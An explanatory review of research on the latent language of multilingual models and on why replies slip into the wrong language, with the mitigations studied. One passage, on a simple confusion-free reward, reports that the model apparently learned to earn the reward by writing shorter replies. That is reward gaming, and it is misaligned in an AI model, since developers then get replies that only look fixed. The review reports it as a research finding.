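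Reasoning in English helps stronger models less. *DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested several models in 12 Southeast Asian languages, asking them to show their steps either in English or in the language of the question. Answers were as good or better with English steps throughout. English helped more with school science than with school mathematics, and more in languages with little text available, such as Khmer and Lao. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost equally well either way on school mathematics, even in those languages.

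That result is encouraging, with some reservations. Strong models get nearly all of these problems right, so a difference would be hard to detect. The researchers also changed the language of the instructions and the steps at the same time. Gemini 2.5 Pro thinks in a hidden trace before it writes its visible steps, so it could have solved a Khmer problem in English and then explained the solution in Khmer.

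Newer models have even less to gain from reasoning in English. When told to reason in the language of the problem, Gemini 3.7 Flash got 96.4% of the mathematics problems right in the low-resource languages, against 99.2% in English. In science, the figures were 86.1% and 86.5%. Switching to English reasoning would probably raise scores by no more than those gaps, which also include mistakes in understanding the question.

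The case for reasoning in English is therefore strongest for small open models, competition-level mathematics, and languages such as Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. It is weak for everyday writing and for school problems in leading models, where reasoning in a language the user can read lowers scores by a point or two at most. Many cases in between remain unmeasured, notably how the leading closed models perform on very hard problems when their hidden traces must also be in the user's language.

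## Does a model process other languages through English internally?

A model that answers a Swahili prompt in Swahili, with no English in its thinking trace, could still be processing it through English in its intermediate layers. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 news article about a machine that "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". Many researchers and journalists assumed something like this, but as far as Wendler and colleagues knew, nobody had tested it.

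The evidence since then is mixed. In models trained mostly on English, the representations in the intermediate layers resemble English words more than words of other languages. But these models seem to turn words from different languages into shared representations of meaning, rather than translate a question into English and answer it there. The shared representations seem to lie closer to English when English dominates the training text.

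### How the logit lens works

A state is the list of numbers that a model keeps for a token. In the smallest Llama 2 model, each state has 4,096 numbers. After the last of its 32 layers, this model multiplies the state by its output matrix, a table with one row of 4,096 numbers for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

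The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies this last step early. States have the same length at every layer, so the calculation works for any of them:

scores = U × h

P(token t) = e^(score of t) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Here h is the state after the chosen layer, U is the output matrix and e is about 2.718. (The software first rescales h, as the model would after its last layer.)

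Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and the state after layer 20 gave "loan" a score of 5, "mkopo" 3 and "river" 0. Raising e to each score gives about 148, 20 and 1, which add up to 169. The lens would therefore give "loan" a probability of 88%, "mkopo" 12% and "river" less than 1%.

In other words, "loan" is the word most likely to come out if the model stopped at layer 20.

### One word on its way from French to Chinese

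Wendler and colleagues used prompts with only one sensible next word. One prompt lists the French words for virtue, seat, snow and mountain with their Chinese translations, then gives the French word *fleur* and leaves its translation blank. The right answer is 花 ("flower").

They chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so the lens gives the probabilities of 花 and "flower" directly. They don't have to guess which language a word fragment belongs to.

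In roughly the first half of the layers, neither word has a noticeable probability, and the lens produces tokens that don't fit the prompt. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rises sharply, although the prompt contains no English. The probability of the Chinese word rises slowly and passes that of "flower" near the end, and the model outputs the Chinese word.

The pattern held across 353 prompts for translating German, French or Russian into Chinese, and in all three sizes of Llama 2. The table shows the three phases in the largest model, which has 80 layers.

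| Layers | Entropy of the lens's probabilities | Token energy | Language with the highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

Entropy here measures how widely probability is spread over tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it can't exceed about 15 bits, so at 14 bits the lens hardly favours any token. An entropy of one to two bits is equivalent to a choice between two to four equally likely tokens.

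The English phase also appeared when the model filled in a missing word in a sentence, and in most languages when it only had to repeat a word. Chinese repetition was an exception, with the probability of the Chinese word rising alongside that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suggest this is because all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German ones and 13% of the Russian ones. If so, the English phase should be more pronounced in languages like Swahili, whose words usually take several tokens, but they did not test any.

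### Concepts that lie closer to English

Wendler and colleagues reject the idea that Llama 2 translates *fleur* into "flower" and then "flower" into 花, because of the token energy in the table. Token energy measures how closely a state lines up with the rows of the output matrix, compared with how closely those rows line up with each other. When it is low, most of the state has no effect on the scores the lens calculates.

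Token energy stayed near 20% until layer 70 and rose only as Chinese replaced English. This suggests that the model had not yet produced the word "flower" by layer 50, because token energy should be higher when a model is about to output a word. The rest of the state could be holding other information that later layers need, such as the context and the language of the answer.

Wendler and colleagues therefore propose that the middle layers work in a "concept space", where a state representing the idea of a flower, for example, lies near the words for "flower" in several languages. It lies nearest the English word because the model saw much more English in training. The last layers then turn the concept into a word in the target language. On this account, English is still a kind of pivot, but only in the sense that the concepts are biased towards English.

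The two readings predict different mistakes. If the model went through the English word "bat", it would confuse the animal with the club, which is how Zhang and colleagues explained why ChatGPT mixed up the Chinese words. If it used a concept that was only close to the English word, it could still distinguish the two.

The concept space is an interpretation, and Wendler and colleagues admit they know little about its structure. They tested mainly Llama 2, on very simple tasks, though a first check on the similar-sized Mistral 7B showed the same pattern.

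### Content words and grammatical words

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) applied the lens to whole sentences. They had four open models each write 720 sentences across French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For every word, they decoded the model's internal states and checked whether the English equivalent appeared.

When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French text about a boat on a lake, English words for water, lake and sun appeared in its layers before the French ones, but *le* and *du* did not appear in English first. Across the models tested, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, though in Llama 3.1 and Aya, grammatical words such as prepositions and articles rarely did.

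The share of words with an English equivalent in the layers varied a lot between models. These are the figures for Mandarin:

| Model | Languages in its training, by Schut and colleagues' count | Mandarin words that appeared in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

English appeared less often in models trained on more languages. This is only suggestive, because there were just four models and they differ in many other ways. Schut and colleagues mention size as another possible cause. The measure also can't show whether a word passed through English if both languages spell it the same way, as with "water" in English and Dutch.

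Schut and colleagues conclude that models make their main decisions about meaning in a space centred on English, which is a somewhat stronger claim than Wendler and colleagues make. But the results for grammatical words make a literal translation step less likely, because a system that wrote an English sentence and then translated it would need English articles and prepositions too.

### When the model has learned a lot of Japanese

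If English leads only because of its share of the training text, another language should be able to take its place. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three models of 13 billion parameters. The study used words that take several tokens and multiplied the probabilities of the successive tokens at each layer. The table shows which language's words the middle layers gave higher probability to when a model filled in a missing Japanese word.

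| Model | English in training | Japanese in training | Languages in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 0.1% | English |
| Swallow (Llama 2 with further training) | 10% of the further training | 90% of the further training | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 50% | 50% | almost only Japanese |

Swallow's further training added 100 billion tokens to the 2 trillion already used to train Llama 2. Japanese made up only about 4% of the total, yet it became visible in the middle layers. Training on a language last may give it more influence than expected from its share of the data.

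The target language also mattered. LLM-jp's middle layers favoured Japanese over English when the model had to produce a Chinese word, but favoured English when it had to produce a French word, so the model does not have one fixed pivot language.

*What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of this research, added models specialised in Chinese, French and Arabic. Most models made by further training an English-centred model in another language still relied mainly on English. Most of those trained from the start on a balanced mix of English and another language relied on the other language. The exception was Lucie, a French model, which sometimes favoured English words. This may be a measurement error, because some of the English test words are also French words.

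When translating, the balanced Japanese model sometimes passed through two latent languages before reaching the target language, first the one closer to the source and then the one closer to the target. Zhong and colleagues saw the same pattern in a Chinese model.

These results are good evidence against the claim that every model works through English. But they don't show that LLM-jp works through Japanese, because they come from the same lens and the same objection about concepts applies.

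### The lens can only report words

The logit lens can describe a state only with tokens from the model's vocabulary. The output matrix has a row for "flower" and one for 花, but none for the idea of a flower apart from any language. If a state represented only that idea, the lens would still return words, and in a model trained mostly on English those would probably be English. An English readout could therefore come from a state that represents either an English word or a language-neutral concept.

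Words that take several tokens are another problem. If the vocabulary has no single token for *mkopo*, the lens can show only its first piece, which might begin many other words, while "loan" is much easier to recognise. Zhong and colleagues' multiplication solves this only when the researcher already knows which word to look for.

The lens also assumes that a given pattern of numbers means the same thing in every layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published in July 2026, introduces a method that drops this assumption. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the state affects what the model writes at that point and later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. They used the result, a matrix J, to convert the state before the final step. Leaving out the rescaling, the formula becomes:

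P = softmax(U × J × h)

This Jacobian lens gives meaningful words in earlier layers, where the logit lens often gives nonsense. But it still outputs single vocabulary tokens, so it can't by itself distinguish an English word from a concept represented close to one.

Mathematics avoids part of the problem, because the answer can be the same number in every language. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) used the lens to track the rank of the correct answer at each layer, on school and competition problems. The rank changed across layers in much the same way in every language. Internal states were also more similar to those for English in languages with plenty of training text, which the researchers read as evidence of a reasoning path centred on English. But similar states for French and English, for example, don't show that the model processes French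 through English, because both languages may have converged on a shared space.

### Three probes, three answers

In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) tested how much the choice of method affects the result. They applied three probes to the same states in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The first probe was the logit lens. The second was the tuned lens, which adds a correction for each layer, trained to predict the model's final state. The third, which does not use the vocabulary, learns where states usually lie when the model reads text in each language, then estimates which language's region a new state falls in.

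On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave much more probability to English than the other two methods did. The gap was especially clear in the third quarter of the layers of models such as Llama 3.1, where the logit lens still showed a strong English signal while the probe based on regions already favoured the language of the question.

None of the three methods is neutral. The tuned lens is trained to match the final state, which pushes it towards the language of the answer, so Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it. The region-based probe learns from the input language, so it may be biased towards that language. Bayazit and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true latent language, so their comparison can't show which probe is best.

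Some differences between models can be seen with a single probe. In logit lens studies of translation between languages other than English, English was a stronger competitor in Llama 2 than in Aya, and weaker still in Apertus, the Swiss multilingual model. This agrees with the results on training languages from Schut et al. and Zhong et al. Saying that one model leans more towards English than another is therefore safer than saying that a model thinks in English.

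Bayazit and colleagues also expected instruction tuning, a part of post-training that often uses mostly English examples, to push a model's internal states towards English, but it had little systematic effect. Post-training seems to strongly influence which language a model replies in, so the reply language and the latent language can probably change separately.

### Changing the states

The results so far come from reading a model's states, which can show that a state resembles an English word but not that the model uses the resemblance to reach its answer. To test whether it does, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes.

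Schut and colleagues did this with steering vectors, which push a model towards a topic. To make a vector for love, for example, they subtract the state for "hate" from the state for "love". They then add the result to the model's state as it writes:

v = h(love) − h(hate)

new h = h + γ × v

The number γ sets how strong the push is. For each topic, the researchers made vectors from sentences in different languages and used them to push the model while it was writing in French, German, Dutch or Mandarin. A push counted as successful if the model's sentence contained the target word and was still coherent.

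Vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even better than vectors made from sentences in the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that the model selects words for the topic in English. The result does show that English has a special position, but it is equally consistent with a space shared between languages, because an English vector that produces a French sentence about animals must carry meaning that the French output can use. English vectors might also work better because the model has seen more English sentences and so represents them more precisely.

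They also mixed the models' internal states for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in Dutch and in English. Accuracy on the mixtures generally fell between the accuracy in each language, so the models seem to represent the fact at least partly separately from the language. The models tended to answer these mixtures in English. Since a mixture leaves the language open, this is close to a default in the strict sense, though no ordinary prompt creates such a state.

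### Swapping parts of a thought in Claude

In 2025, Anthropic carried out the most detailed intervention on a commercial model, examining how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers broke the model's activity into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as size or the French language. They then traced which features contributed to the answer.

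The model did much of its processing with the same features in all three languages. Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in the simplified diagrams for every language.

They then replaced one group of features at a time. In the first two rows below, the replacements came from English prompts.

| Features replaced | What the model produced |
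|---|---|
| "opposite" with "synonym" | a synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| "small" with "hot" | the opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| the prompt's language with another language | the opposite of "small", in the other language |

These swaps are strong evidence that the model handles the task, the word and the language separately. If Claude had used separate circuits for French and Chinese, features taken from an English prompt should not have produced correct answers in those languages. However, swapping "opposite" for "synonym" required activating the new features at about six times their normal strength.

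The shared features for "large" nevertheless often connected more strongly and directly to the English word than to the French or Chinese word. Output in other languages relied more on additional features specific to that language. The researchers conclude that Claude's representations are multilingual, with English as the default for output.

The swaps directly support the claim that languages share features, but the claim that English is the default rests mainly on the strengths of connections in the researchers' diagrams. Even with English as the default, Claude normally replies in French when asked in French, because the features for French override the default.

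The researchers also compared the features that respond to a paragraph with those that respond to its translation. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. Models may therefore share more features across languages as they improve.

### Retraining models with less English, or none

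The swaps can't show whether English is needed to create a shared space, because Claude learned from a lot of English. To test this, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. English made up 20% to 90% of the training text, depending on the model, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese split the rest equally. They trained one more model on only those four languages, with 25% each.

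A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that researchers train to imitate part of a model's calculations with features that are easier to interpret. Each feature can contribute to several later layers, so researchers can follow its influence through the model. Harrasse and colleagues gave every feature a multilingual score, based on how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

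score = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅) ÷ log 5

Here p₁ is the share of the feature's activity in the first language, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five languages scores 1.

In all the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end. The model trained without English followed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. A shared space in the middle layers therefore doesn't require English or any dominant language. Harrasse and colleagues call this space a "pivot language", but it isn't a human language.

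English still affected the features for other languages. These overlapped with the features for English by 77% to 84%, and the overlap rose with the share of English in training. The features for the other languages overlapped even more with each other, at 89%, which is hard to explain if each language reached the shared space only through English.

The researchers also changed the output language directly by switching off the features for one language in the last layers and adding those for another. This moved the right word in the new language much higher in the model's ranking, but making it the top choice usually took further adjustments. Faults in these layers may help explain why some replies come out in the wrong language.

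These models are tiny by current standards, with at most 178 million parameters. The pattern also appeared in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, but not in models with only four layers. Varying the training text gives good evidence about the effects of the language mix, at least in models this size. The scores are measurements, as is the finding that English has fewer of the constantly active language features than other languages. Harrasse and colleagues interpret that finding as a sign that English is the default output.

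### Are the shared parts really free of English?

In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea that a model must be thinking in English if its internal states look like English. They examined 20 open models, from the first Llama to Gemma 3, in English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German.

They looked for neurons, meaning single rows or columns of a model's parameters, that noticeably change its output when set to zero. They called a neuron shared if it mattered for all six languages, and exclusive to a given language if it mattered for that language but not for all six. Each group made up only about 0.3% of a model's neurons.

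Switching off either group made the models much worse at predicting text, while switching off the same number of random neurons did almost nothing. To compare the two groups, Chen and colleagues calculated the damage per neuron:

importance = (damage from switching off shared neurons ÷ their number) ÷ (damage from switching off exclusive neurons ÷ their number)

A value above 1 means that a shared neuron matters more than an exclusive one. The values tended to rise from one generation of models to the next, along with scores on multilingual tests. The ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose too. Chen and colleagues conclude that newer models are developing a form of abstract thought that doesn't belong to any language.

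Because the researchers switched neurons off, this is causal evidence that the models depend on shared parts, but it doesn't rule out an English pivot. If a model translated everything into English, the neurons that process English would matter for all six languages, and the researchers would have counted them as shared. Separating the two explanations would require showing that the shared neurons work in a way that doesn't favour English.

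Research on grammar is more helpful here. Harrasse and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brinkmann and others, which found that models use shared features for grammatical concepts across very different languages. But Harrasse and colleagues' own models used largely separate circuits for each language to choose articles and similar words, as Schut and colleagues' results would suggest. A model can evidently share an abstract category such as number or tense across languages but use separate circuits for the words that express it. Neither result suggests that French grammar passes through English words.

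Bayazit and colleagues also cite interventions by Dumas and others (2025) that partly separated the concept a model expresses from the language it uses. These results and the swaps in Claude make a shared conceptual space much more likely than literal translation, at least for single words and simple facts. The question is more open for longer reasoning, because most of these interventions changed only one word or one topic.

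### Does the latent language affect the answer?

Zhong and colleagues found cases where a model seems to process Japanese through English. When they asked Llama 2 in Japanese which month the Japanese school year starts, its middle layers favoured September, when the school year starts in the United States. The right answer, April, appeared only in layers near the end. When asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama 2 answered "English", written in Japanese, while Swallow and LLM-jp answered "Japanese".

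Both cases fit the idea that a model whose latent language is English also draws on American facts. But Llama 2 was also trained on far less Japanese text than the other two models, and might have learned less about Japan. Zhong and colleagues read the models' internal states without changing them, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested whether a model does better when it keeps to one latent language. The researchers tried to disrupt the latent language of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and LLM-jp-3 by adding long passages about the culture and history of Japan, China or the English-speaking world. The passages took up 20% to 100% of the model's maximum input length. At each length, they measured how steadily the later layers favoured one language and how many translation and geography or culture questions the model got right.

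They expected accuracy to fall as the latent language became less stable. This happened in some cases, such as LLM-jp-3 answering English questions after English passages, where the correlation between instability and accuracy was −0.97. But for Gemma 3 on English questions, accuracy rose with instability, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.98. They conclude that a consistent latent language isn't always necessary for good answers, because models can adjust to the target language in their last layers.

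The correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each is based on only five levels of added text. Gemma 3's instability score stayed between 0.02 and 0.03 while its accuracy after Japanese passages fell from 31% to 19%. Qwen 2.5 got almost none of the Japanese or Chinese questions right at any level, so its accuracy could hardly fall. Long irrelevant passages can also distract a model without affecting its latent language.

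The score also measures whether the latent language is stable, not whether it is English, so a model that consistently favoured English would score highly. A better test would keep the question the same, shift only the internal state towards or away from English, and count the correct answers. Schut and colleagues shifted the internal state in this way for topics.

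## What causes a slip into English, and what prevents it?

A slip into the wrong language starts at a single token. If the model produces an English token partway through a Korean sentence, the reply may return to Korean or continue in English. Stray English words and whole replies in English seem to have partly different causes. Stray words appear mostly where several next tokens are plausible, and a filter can block most of them as the model writes. Whole replies in English, like those of Llama 2 and Llama 3, probably come mainly from English-centred post-training, and including a small share of multilingual examples in that training can nearly eliminate them.

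### The point where the language changes

Marchisio and colleagues use the term "confusion point" for the position where the wrong language first appears. They had Command R, one of Cohere's models, write 100 tokens in reply to each of 15 Chinese prompts. It switched into English at nine of the 1,500 token positions.

Chatbots usually don't take the most probable token every time, because that makes text repetitive. Instead, the software keeps a group of the most likely tokens, called the nucleus, and draws one at random according to their probabilities. In this test, the nucleus was the smallest group whose probabilities added up to at least 75%. It held an average of 3.56 tokens at the nine confusion points and 1.61 elsewhere. At one confusion point, the English word "called" was the third most likely candidate, with a 22% chance. Nine cases are few, but they suggest that the model slips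 into English where no next word is clearly the most likely.

In the research behind the Language Confusion Gate, a filter developed at Alibaba, Zhang and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B as it translated English sentences into other languages. When a token in the wrong language was among the candidates, it was the most likely one 56.74% of the time, so random sampling alone often doesn't explain these slips. But a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time, so a suitable word was nearly always available.

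A single token can determine the language of the rest of a reply. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze examined confusion points, where a reply switches into the wrong language. They replaced the token at each confusion point in Llama 3 8B's replies with one from a version of the model fine-tuned on multilingual conversations. The line-level pass rate, which is the share of replies with every line in the correct language, rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. It rose from 19% to 60% in German and from 23% to 45% in Korean.

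### Why a lower temperature helps only sometimes

Temperature, T, is a setting that controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new P(token) = P(token)^(1/T) ÷ sum of P^(1/T) over all tokens

Below a temperature of 1, likely tokens become even likelier. At zero, the software always takes the top one.

Suppose a model is writing in Korean about a loan, and three tokens could come next: 대출 (50%) and 융자 (20%), which both mean "loan", and the English word itself (30%). At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares these probabilities to get 0.25, 0.04 and 0.09, then divides each by their total, 0.38. The chance of the English word falls from 30% to 24%. If the English word had the 50% and 대출 the 30%, the same setting would raise the chance of English from 50% to 66%.

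Masking sets the probability of the English word to zero and rescales the others. 대출 then has a 60% chance of being chosen and 융자 a 40% chance, even when the English word was the most likely choice before masking.

| Setting | Chance of English if a Korean word leads | Chance of English if English leads |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 30% | 50% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 24% | 66% |
| Temperature 0 | 0% | 100% |
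| English masked | 0% | 0% |

Both cases occur in practice. For Command R, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the word-level pass rate from 86.5% to 97.2%, and in Japanese from 74.5% to 96.9%. For Qwen3-8B, always choosing the most likely token only reduced the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 4.2%.

Temperature also had little effect on whole lines in the wrong language. Command R's line-level pass rate rose from 96.8% at a temperature of 1 to 98.8% at zero. When English prompts asked for another language, the rate rose from 64.0% to 68.1%, so almost a third of those replies still had at least one line in the wrong language at a temperature of zero.

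### Why the wrong token ranks so high

Part of the explanation is geometric. A token's score, the product of the model's final state and the token's row in the output matrix, can also be written as:

score = length of the state × length of the row × cosine of the angle between them

The state is the same for every candidate, so a token with a longer row gets a higher score for an equally good fit. Zhang and colleagues found that the longest 5% of rows in Qwen3-8B included 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens and 4.61% of Latin-script tokens, but only 0.14% of tokens in other scripts, such as Thai and Arabic. A Thai token therefore often has to fit better than an English one to get the same score. This can't explain slips between English and Chinese, since both have many long rows.

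Nie and colleagues looked for a cause in the layers of Llama 3 8B, using the tuned lens to list the ten most likely tokens at each layer. In correct replies, the target language overtook English in the last few layers, as it had in Llama 2, but at confusion points English stayed ahead. On this account, the model slips into English when it fails to complete the final step from a concept to a word in the user's language.

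Some of that contrast was bound to appear. The researchers sorted the cases by which language came out, and the tuned lens learns to match the model's final state. Their experiment with individual neurons is better evidence. They measured how much each neuron contributed to the wrong token:

importance = log P(wrong token with the neuron) − log P(wrong token without it)

The most important neurons were concentrated in the last layers. The researchers picked the 100 neurons whose importance fell most in the multilingual version of the model and set them to zero, which raised the share of lines in the right language from 35.7% to 77.8%. Switching off the 100 neurons that most often ranked as important had no effect, probably because many of them do general work needed for any reply.

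*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* (2026) gives a similar account. It describes one process that keeps a reply in the target language and another that represents the reply's meaning across languages. Slips tend to occur when the meaning process becomes strong enough to weaken the one that maintains the language. This fits the evidence for a shared conceptual space in the middle layers, because a reply can have the right meaning in the wrong language.

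Models can slip into Chinese in the same way. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2026) found unwanted Chinese in replies from Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, most often in Thai and Arabic text. They also found that a model's internal features for a language are unusually active when it switches to that language. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that the Chinese feature becomes more active over several tokens before the first Chinese token appears. Subtracting that feature just before the switch made slips rarer, while subtracting the feature for an unrelated language had almost no effect.

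### How post-training creates the habit

Marchisio and colleagues compared base models with the assistants made from them. The table shows line-level pass rates on prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese.

| Model | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |
| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% |

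The base versions of Llama nearly always continued in the language of the prompt, so pretraining on mostly English text did not by itself make them revert to English. Post-training made Llama revert to English, but it removed most wrong-language answers from Cohere's models. A base model could also reply in the right language without giving a useful answer. The base version of Command R, for example, often translated a prompt instead of answering it.

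Cohere's researchers then fine-tuned that base model in different ways. Preference tuning, which appears in two of the rows, trains a model to favour the better of two replies.

| Version of the Command R base model | Prompts in the reply language | English prompts asking for another language |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 86.2% | 1.1% |
| Fine-tuned on English examples | 77.8% | 78.3% |
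| The same, plus English preference tuning | 74.3% | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuned on multilingual examples | 98.3% | 78.2% |
| The same, plus multilingual preference tuning | 98.9% | 89.4% |

English-only training made the model worse at answering people in their own language. In Arabic, the pass rate fell from 94.9% to 54.1% after the first stage. Training that included multilingual examples nearly eliminated the problem, even though 90% of its data was still in English. The multilingual examples made no difference when an English prompt asked for a reply in another language, probably because that task mostly tests whether a model follows English instructions.

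This is good evidence that English-centred post-training causes reversion, but the effect was smaller than in Llama. Command R's average fell by 12 points after both English-only stages, while Llama 3's assistant scored 49 points below its base model across all 15 languages. Meta may have trained its assistant for longer, or on data that differed in other ways.

Preference tuning also lowered the word-level pass rate, from 96.2% to 90.9% when all the data was in English and from 95.5% to 93.4% when it was multilingual. A developer can therefore eliminate replies written entirely in English and still end up with more stray English words.

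### Changing the prompt

Complicated prompts cause more confusion, but their length doesn't seem to be the reason. When Marchisio and colleagues divided these prompts into three groups by length, Command R passed 42.7% of the short ones, 28.1% of the medium and 38.0% of the long. The position of the language instruction mattered more. Command R passed about 86% of prompts with a separate instruction at the start or end, such as "Reply in French", but 69% of those that named the language within a longer request, as in "an essay in Korean". For GPT-4, the difference was at most a few points.

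Worked examples help a base model reply in the right language. Adding five questions with answers raised the rate at which Command R's base version did so from 86.2% to 99.0% when the prompt was in the reply language, and from 1.1% to 95.0% when an English prompt asked for a reply in another language. The examples were in different languages from the expected reply, so the model must have learned the task from them rather than just copied their language.

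The same remedy can make an assistant worse. A single example, again in a different language, raised the finished Command R's pass rate from 68.1% to 82.9% on English prompts asking for another language, but lowered it from 98.6% to 68.3% on prompts in the reply language. When the prompt was in English and the example wasn't, only 5.5% of the replies passed. Examples in an assistant's prompt should therefore be in the language of the expected reply.

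Explaining the problem to the model does little to prevent it. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a description of language confusion and a corrected Korean sentence, the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell only from 4.5% to 4.2%. System prompts that set a rule for the reply language have had uneven results in conversations that mix languages.

### Training against mixed replies

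Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* that ordinary training never explicitly penalises the wrong language. They tracked two small open models, SmolLM2 and OLMo2, through pretraining and found that replies mixing Korean with other languages became steadily more probable, as did purely Korean ones. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because both kinds of reply could become more probable while one remained much more probable than the other.

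Their remedy, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), uses pairs of replies to the same prompt. For a Korean request for travel tips, the preferred reply is a list in Korean and the rejected one is the same list in English. Training raises the probability of the Korean reply and also reduces a penalty:

penalty = log(1 + odds of the rejected reply ÷ odds of the preferred reply)

The odds are P ÷ (1 − P), where P is the reply's average probability per token. If the English reply has odds of 1 and the Korean one odds of 4, the penalty is log 1.25, or about 0.22. If the odds are swapped, the penalty is log 5, or about 1.61.

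After this training, both models wrote almost entirely in Korean. The share of OLMo2's sentences that were at least 90% Korean rose from 86.8% to 99.95% at a temperature of 1, and from 30.4% to 98.8% at 1.2. But fine-tuning on the Korean replies alone worked nearly as well, so most of the benefit probably came from those replies rather than from the penalty.

Evidence is mixed on whether the method lowers accuracy. Lee and colleagues found no significant loss on a Korean multiple-choice test. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method to other models with multilingual data, accuracy on a test of regional knowledge fell from 61.4% to 57.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 46.1% to 43.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. They had an interest in the result because they were comparing the method with their own filter, but a loss of this size is plausible, since rejecting a whole reply also penalises its correct parts.

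Choo and colleagues therefore train the model only at the confusion point. Their method takes the most likely candidate tokens there, extends each by three tokens to see which language it leads to, and shifts probability towards those that lead to the right language. The relative probabilities of the acceptable candidates stay roughly the same. They report fewer slips than with methods that train on whole replies, and better accuracy on other tasks.

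They also tried a simpler scheme, with a reward of +1 for a reply without confusion and −1 for any other, but the model's replies kept getting shorter during training. The model has fewer chances to slip in a short reply, so it may have been learning to earn the reward by writing less.

Developers can also use a model's internal features for each language to guide fine-tuning. In tests on five models and three languages, Deng and colleagues cut unwanted switching by more than half compared with standard fine-tuning, and eliminated it in one case. Scores on six multilingual benchmarks stayed the same or improved.

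### Editing neurons

Zeroing 100 neurons takes much less computation than retraining a model, but its effect varies by language. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, it raised the share of lines in the right language from 24% to 89% for Chinese and from 28% to 89% for Russian, but only from 24% to 40% for Korean. *Language Arithmetics* (2025), which tested steering models by adding to or multiplying the activity of such neurons, also found that the method works better for high-resource languages. Speakers of low-resource languages may therefore benefit least.

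The edit also lowered average accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 46.4% to 44.9%. The drops were larger in Vietnamese (46% to 37%) and Russian (37% to 30%). Scores on judging whether a review was positive or negative barely changed.

Nie and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that editing matches multilingual fine-tuning for most languages. The fine-tuned version wrote 98% of its lines in the right language, and the edited model came within five percentage points of it only in Portuguese, Italian and Chinese. The researchers also needed the fine-tuned version to find the neurons to edit, and anyone who has that version could use it instead, although it sometimes put HTML tags in its replies, probably because of messy training data. For now, the experiment is more useful as evidence of what causes the slip into English than as a way to prevent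 it.

### Filtering tokens as the model writes

The Language Confusion Gate is a small network that filters the model's candidate tokens without changing the model itself. Before each token, it uses the model's final state to predict which kinds of script should be allowed next. If a disallowed Latin, Chinese or Japanese token is among the candidates about to be sampled, the gate masks it. Zhang and colleagues trained the gate on about 78,000 samples in more than 200 languages. As training targets, they used the model's own most likely tokens, after correcting for the advantage of tokens with long rows in the output matrix.

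The table shows the share of translations with stray characters, without and with the gate.

| Model | Latin letters | Chinese or Japanese characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.1%, 2.0% | 4.5%, 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4%, 2.9% | 3.0%, 0.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.4%, 0.4% | 1.0%, 0.0% |
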